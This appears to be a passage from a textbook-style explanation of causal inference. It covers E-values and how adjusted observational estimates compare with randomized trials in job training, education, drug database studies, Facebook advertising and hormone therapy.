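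The E-value also depends on how the researcher expresses the effect. For the same study of income and death, Inoue and colleagues report 1.86 from the risk ratio, 1.58 from the odds ratio and 1.46 from the risk difference. Part of the gap comes from an approximation that converts odds ratios into risk ratios when the outcome is common. It is therefore not worth arguing over whether an E-value is above or below 1.5.

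E-values are easy to calculate. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, asked four language models for 11 published E-values. Three models got all of them right, and the fourth was off by up to 0.23. The models also suggested plausible unmeasured confounders, which is closer to what a researcher needs help with.

Ding and VanderWeele prefer a table to a single number. Their table for smoking gives the lowest possible effect when a confounder's associations with smoking and with lung cancer have strengths from 1.2 to 10. Even when both are 10, smoking still at least doubles the risk of lung cancer. Readers who disagree about the likely confounders can look up their own answers in such a table.

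The table and the E-value both start from the adjusted estimate and address only bias from a missing confounder. If the hospital's researchers had adjusted for the next day's fever, through which the drug works, they could still calculate an E-value, but it would measure the fragility of an estimate that was already wrong.

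## How adjusted estimates compare with randomized experiments

An E-value measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, but not how strong hidden confounders usually are. Researchers can get some idea of that by comparing adjusted estimates with the results of randomized trials. In a *within-study comparison*, they keep a trial's treated group, replace its control group with untreated people from outside the trial, adjust for the measured variables, and check how close the estimate comes to the trial's result. In other versions, they estimate the same effect entirely from ordinary records.

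Suppose each hospital tests its drug on 1,000 new patients, tossing a coin to decide who gets it. If the adjusted estimate is correct for the first hospital, about 22.5% of its treated patients and 30% of its untreated patients die. In the second hospital, where a hidden trait determines who dies, about 25.5% of each group die. The two hospitals had identical records, so the same adjusted estimate matches the first trial but not the second.

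Agreement between an adjusted estimate and a trial is limited evidence that the adjustment worked. The trial has chance error too. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around a benefit of 7.5 points runs from about 2 to 13, so an adjusted estimate that is wrong by 4 points would seem to agree. Errors can also cancel, for example if a hidden confounder makes the drug look better and mistakes in recording severity make it look worse. Agreement for one drug is a reason to trust adjustment for another only if doctors choose patients for both in similar ways. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the trial and the records may cover different patients or different ways of giving the drug.

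### Job training

In the 1970s, an American programme called the National Supported Work demonstration gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training, then helped them look for work. The men in the programme were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. A randomly chosen half of the applicants formed a control group.

The economist Robert LaLonde used this trial in 1986 to test the statistical methods of the day. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reprint LaLonde's tables and reanalyse the data. Among the men, 297 trainees earned $886 more in 1978 than the 425 controls. LaLonde then replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (2,490 men) and the Current Population Survey (15,922 men). These men were about ten years older than the trainees. Before the programme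 they had earned $19,000 and $14,000 a year on average, while the trainees had earned $3,000. Here are some of LaLonde's estimates of the effect of training on yearly earnings:

| Adjusted for | Compared with Panel Study men | Compared with Population Survey men |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Age, education, race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| All measured variables, including 1975 earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 |
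| (Randomized trial) | +$886 | +$886 |

Adjustment removed over 80% of the error in both columns, yet a researcher without the trial would still have concluded that training lowered the men's earnings. LaLonde tried seven models on six comparison groups, some of which he had narrowed to men who resembled the trainees. Of the 42 estimates, 30 were negative and only two came within $300 of the benchmark. The benchmark is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about −$50 to $1,800, but many of the estimates were thousands of dollars away.

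In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed LaLonde's data and reached the opposite conclusion from his. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, which left 185 trainees. The trial estimate of the effect in this subset was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to discard men from the survey data who did not resemble any trainee, and their adjusted estimates came close to the trial's.

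Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with ten methods, from simple regression to machine learning, all adjusting for the same ten variables. With the Population Survey as the comparison group, the unadjusted difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the experimental benchmark of $1,794. When they trimmed the sample to improve overlap, the estimates were closer together and centred on the benchmark.

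Imbens and Xu do not take this as a success for adjustment, and their other results support that view. They applied the same methods to earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect had to be zero, but every method estimated a large loss. This check is limited because it must leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and those earnings may be the confounder that the main analysis needs to adjust for. The good result also did not carry over to other data. With the Panel Study men, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, they were all negative, against a benchmark of $306, though chance could explain that gap. Most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were negative too. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subset with the Population Survey as an apparent outlier.

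Even in that subset, some of the agreement came from errors that cancelled out. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for each trainee's combination of traits. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey data, where more than a quarter were negative.

### Students who chose their own lesson

The survey men differed from the trainees in other ways besides how they came to be untreated. For example, they could live in different places and answer different questionnaires. If an adjusted estimate doesn't match the experimental benchmark, these differences may be the reason.

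Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, removed this problem by randomly assigning students either to an experiment or to a group that could choose its lesson. They first gave 445 psychology students a set of tests and questionnaires, then put 235 in the experiment and 210 in the other group. They randomly assigned each student in the experiment to a 15-minute lesson in mathematics or vocabulary. In the other group, 79 students picked mathematics and 131 picked vocabulary. Both groups attended the same lessons and took the same final test.

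| | Gain from mathematics lesson | Gain from vocabulary lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized students | 4.01 points | 8.25 points |
| Students who chose, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students who chose, adjusted by regression for the full set of variables | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Students who chose, adjusted by propensity score for sex, age, marital status and race only | 4.84 | 8.77 |

Regression on the full set of variables removed 84% of the apparent bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary. That set included earlier test scores and whether each student preferred literature to mathematics, which predicted both the choice of lesson and the final scores. Adjusting for only sex, age, marital status and race, which Shadish and colleagues call "predictors of convenience", removed 17% in mathematics and 30% in vocabulary. A researcher who had recorded only those four variables would not have noticed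 the remaining bias, because students with similar propensity scores were well balanced on all four and the imbalance was in variables the researcher had not recorded.

Because the experiment was small, the unadjusted gaps of 1.00 and 0.75 points are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, so some of the "bias" that adjustment removed may have been chance. A brief lesson is also an easy case for adjustment, because nobody refused the treatment, almost nobody dropped out, and the researchers could ask students about their tastes just before they chose.

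### Drug trials and insurance claims

The US Food and Drug Administration funded RCT-DUPLICATE to test whether insurance records can reproduce the results of drug trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's results for 32 trials. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied its rules on who could join, which drugs to compare and what counted as an outcome, and registered it publicly before analysing any outcomes. They then searched three US insurance databases for patients who had just started one of the drugs, and matched them on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics.

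The table gives hazard ratios for five of the trials. A hazard ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes on the drug with the rate on the alternative, so a value below 1 favours the drug.

| Trial | Randomized result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
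| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Across all the trials, the correlation between the randomized and database results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The correlation depends heavily on a few trials, and leaving out one or two outliers could move it anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86. The project's main table gives estimates before and after matching for 29 trials with a single hazard or risk ratio from the databases. Matching moved the estimate closer to the trial's result in 21 of these, moved it further away in 7, and left it unchanged in one. The average gap shrank from about 30% to about 17%. So adjustment usually helped, even though the team had already removed some confounding by comparing only people who were starting a new drug.

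The remaining gaps have different causes. In SAVOR-TIMI, the control patients took a placebo. Insurance records do not show anyone starting a placebo, so the team used patients starting an older and much cheaper type of drug. These patients were probably poorer, and insurance claims contain little information about income, so Wang and Schneeweiss expected some confounding to remain. In IMPACT, patients had to stop their usual treatment when they entered the trial, which can bring on the flare-ups that the trial counted. Few doctors would do this in ordinary practice, so the trial and the database study measured different effects, and adjusting for more variables would not have closed the gap.

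For the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93, and for the other 16 it was 0.53. The team defined "closely" only after seeing the difficulties, so this split could make the method look better than it is. Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, later reanalysed 29 of the pairs. Three features of the trials accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; a requirement that patients stop their usual treatment; and drugs that took a long time to work.

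A larger review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement. It collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study closely imitated the trial. These figures include a July 2026 correction, which changed little. On average the observational studies were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, but only 59% of their estimates came within 20% of the trial's. An earlier paper covering 29 reviews of drug studies, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, shows the same pattern. The typical difference was small, but 43% of the comparisons differed to a degree that the researchers called extreme, so a patient who relies on one study of one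 drug could still be misled.

According to slides from Duke University (2022), the project's team hoped that consistent agreement with trials would justify confidence in database studies where no trial exists. The evidence supports this for questions like those the team tested, which mostly compared drugs that doctors use for similar patients. The team left out trials if the databases lacked the key confounders, but a researcher studying a new question may not know what those are.

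### Advertisements on Facebook

If recording more variables were enough to remove confounding, adjustment should work well in advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in 2019 and 2020, with a median of 7.3 million users each. In each experiment, Facebook randomly kept some users from seeing the advertisement. To imitate a study without randomization, the researchers ignored these users and, among those eligible to see the advertisement, compared people who saw it with people who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

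They used propensity scores and also *double machine learning*, a relative of the doubly robust methods. The table shows the median *lift*, which is the percentage by which the advertisement raised the share of its viewers who took an action:

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
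| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods did better than a raw comparison in roughly 80% of cases. But double machine learning removed at least four-fifths of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the action. An advertiser who relied on it would typically believe a campaign was several times as effective as it was.

Much of the difficulty is that people who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online, regardless of which advertisements they see. Facebook's auctions add to this confounding by showing advertisements to the people most likely to respond. Because a program decides who sees each advertisement, one could in principle adjust for the direct causes of treatment, which always form a valid adjustment set. Those causes are the details of each auction, such as which advertisers took part, what they bid and what Facebook predicted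 about the user at that moment. Advertising platforms typically do not keep these details, because billions of auctions take place every day. Gordon and colleagues had features mostly from the Sunday before the campaign began. They call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem", and doubt that outside analysts with less data would do any better.

### Hormone therapy and the start of follow-up

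A well-known disagreement between observational studies and a randomized trial concerns hormone therapy after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts how a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies estimated that women taking oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times other women's risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of over 16,000 women, reported a ratio of 1.29, suggesting that the treatment raised the risk.

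Confounding is the obvious suspect, since women who took hormones may have been richer and healthier to begin with. But a study can go wrong in this way without any confounding. Suppose 10,000 women start the therapy and 10,000 similar women do not. In each group, 200 women have arteries that make a heart attack likely, and the therapy brings many of those attacks forward:

| Heart attacks | Therapy | No therapy |
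|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40 |
| Next four years | 50 | 80 |
| All five years | 150 | 120 |

Over five years the therapy raises the risk by 25%. Now suppose researchers recruit women who have been on the therapy for a year, along with women who have never taken it, and exclude anyone who has already had a heart attack. They find 50 attacks among 9,900 users and 80 among 9,960 non-users, a ratio of 0.63. The therapy looks protective because the most vulnerable users had their attacks before the study began. In graph terms, the researchers have conditioned on a collider:

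therapy → early heart attack ← vulnerable arteries → later heart attack

The remedy is to start follow-up when each woman starts the therapy, as a trial does. In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues did this with the Nurses' Health Study, one of the large cohorts that had suggested a benefit. They compared women who began the therapy with similar women who did not begin it at that time, and got results similar to the trial's. They concluded that most of the remaining discrepancy could come from differences in the length of follow-up and in how long after menopause the women started. Because they used the same cohort, they removed most of the original discrepancy without measuring any new confounder.

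The second difference is who was in the studies. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, most women in the trial started therapy long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already high. Later analyses suggested that the effects may differ for women who start earlier, an idea known as the timing hypothesis. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compares 26 trials with 47 observational studies and likewise finds that the women in the trials were older and had more illnesses. If the therapy's effect depends on age, the estimates from the trial and the cohorts could both have been correct for their own participants. There may still have been some confounding by wealth or health, but the original gap between the estimates is a poor measure of how much.

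### What the more accurate studies had in common

Measuring what drives people's choices matters more than measuring many variables. Adjusting for students' answers to a few questions about whether they liked mathematics removed more bias than adjusting for their age, sex, race and marital status together. Thousands of variables about Facebook users could not make up for missing data on the ad auctions.

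Earlier values of the outcome are especially useful to adjust for, because whatever affects someone's earnings this year, including unmeasured traits, probably affected them last year too. One year may not be enough. People often enter a training programme just after a bad year, and a single low figure could reflect either a temporary setback or a long time out of work. Imbens and Xu contrast the training data with a study of how prize size affected the later earnings of lottery players in Massachusetts. Players with different winnings also differed in other ways, perhaps because some had bought more tickets, but the researchers had six years of earnings from before the win. Having several earlier years also makes it possible to adjust for some of them and run a placebo test on another, which the lottery data readily passed.

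The groups also have to be comparable. LaLonde's surveys were full of men with steady jobs who would never have joined the programme, so regression had to extrapolate from them to men like the trainees. Discarding them loses little precision. Imbens and Xu calculate that dropping 99% of the Population Survey men would increase the standard error by only about 30% at best, because the 185 trainees limit the precision. A similar problem arises when the records cover different people from the trial. Wang, Tang and colleagues describe two emulations that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of them men, to imitate trials in which 66% of the patients were men. Both gave results that disagreed with the trials they imitated. Good overlap between the groups is not enough, though. On the Panel Study data, trimming made the methods agree with one another but did not bring them to the trial's estimate.

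Finally, follow-up should start when treatment starts. Wang, Tang and colleagues give the example of IDEAL, a trial of whether kidney patients should start dialysis early or late. Researchers who imitated its design in a Swedish registry found a mortality ratio of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial. Conventional analyses of the registry, which let survival affect how patients were classified, reversed the association. Such mistakes seem common. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite a review that found *immortal time bias* in 57% of observational studies. This bias arises when researchers credit a treatment with time that patients had to survive in order to receive it. For example, if a patient gets a drug in the third month but researchers count that patient as treated from the first, they credit the drug with two months in which the patient could not have died.

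These lessons come from looking back at a limited number of comparisons and asking what went right. They fit the theory well, but a researcher who follows all of them can still miss a confounder.

### When the analysts already know the answer

In nearly all of these comparisons, the analysts could look up the trial's result before they started. This matters because analysts make many choices that can affect the estimate. An analyst who wanted to show that LaLonde's surveys could reproduce the trial could have reported only the two estimates out of 42 that came close, and could probably have justified choosing those models. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to recheck their work when the answer looks wrong and stop when it looks right. Failed comparisons may also be less likely to be published in a journal. Only 17 of the 49 studies that Wang, Tang and colleagues reviewed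 had a public protocol.

Researchers can limit this freedom. Shadish and colleagues chose among many propensity models by how well each balanced the students' traits, without looking at the test scores. Gordon and colleagues ran the same procedure on all 1,673 outcomes from their experiments, which left little room to tailor the analysis to any one outcome, and their results were among the worst. The RCT-DUPLICATE team registered every protocol, although for 30 of the 32 trials the result was already public when the team wrote the protocol.

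For the other two trials, which were still running, the team registered its protocols and produced its estimates before the results came out. Both predictions met all three of its criteria for agreement. For CAROLINA, which compared two diabetes drugs, the database gave 0.91 and the trial 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, the figures were 1.35 and 1.28. But the confidence interval in PRONOUNCE ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any plausible estimate would have fallen inside it. In both cases, the database estimate from before matching (0.92 and 1.70) was also inside the trial's interval. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the adjustment worked.

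Less favourable evidence comes from observational studies published before the corresponding trial. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite work by Lars Hemkens and colleagues on 16 such cases. The observational studies made the treatments look considerably better at preventing death than the later trials did, with an average ratio of 1.31 between the two estimates. This may overstate the problem. The studies were not designed to copy a trial, so many may have had the kind of design faults that affected the hormone research. People may also be more likely to run a trial when an observational result looks unusually promising, and such results tend to shrink when repeated, even without confounding. But these studies are closer to ordinary practice than the emulations are, because the researchers had no trial to copy and no known result to aim for.

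By 2023 the RCT-DUPLICATE team had begun predicting the results of seven ongoing trials, of which CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE were the first two to finish. The most informative predictions would be for large trials where the crude and adjusted estimates differ widely, as they did for LEADER, because the trial's result could then show which estimate was closer to the truth.
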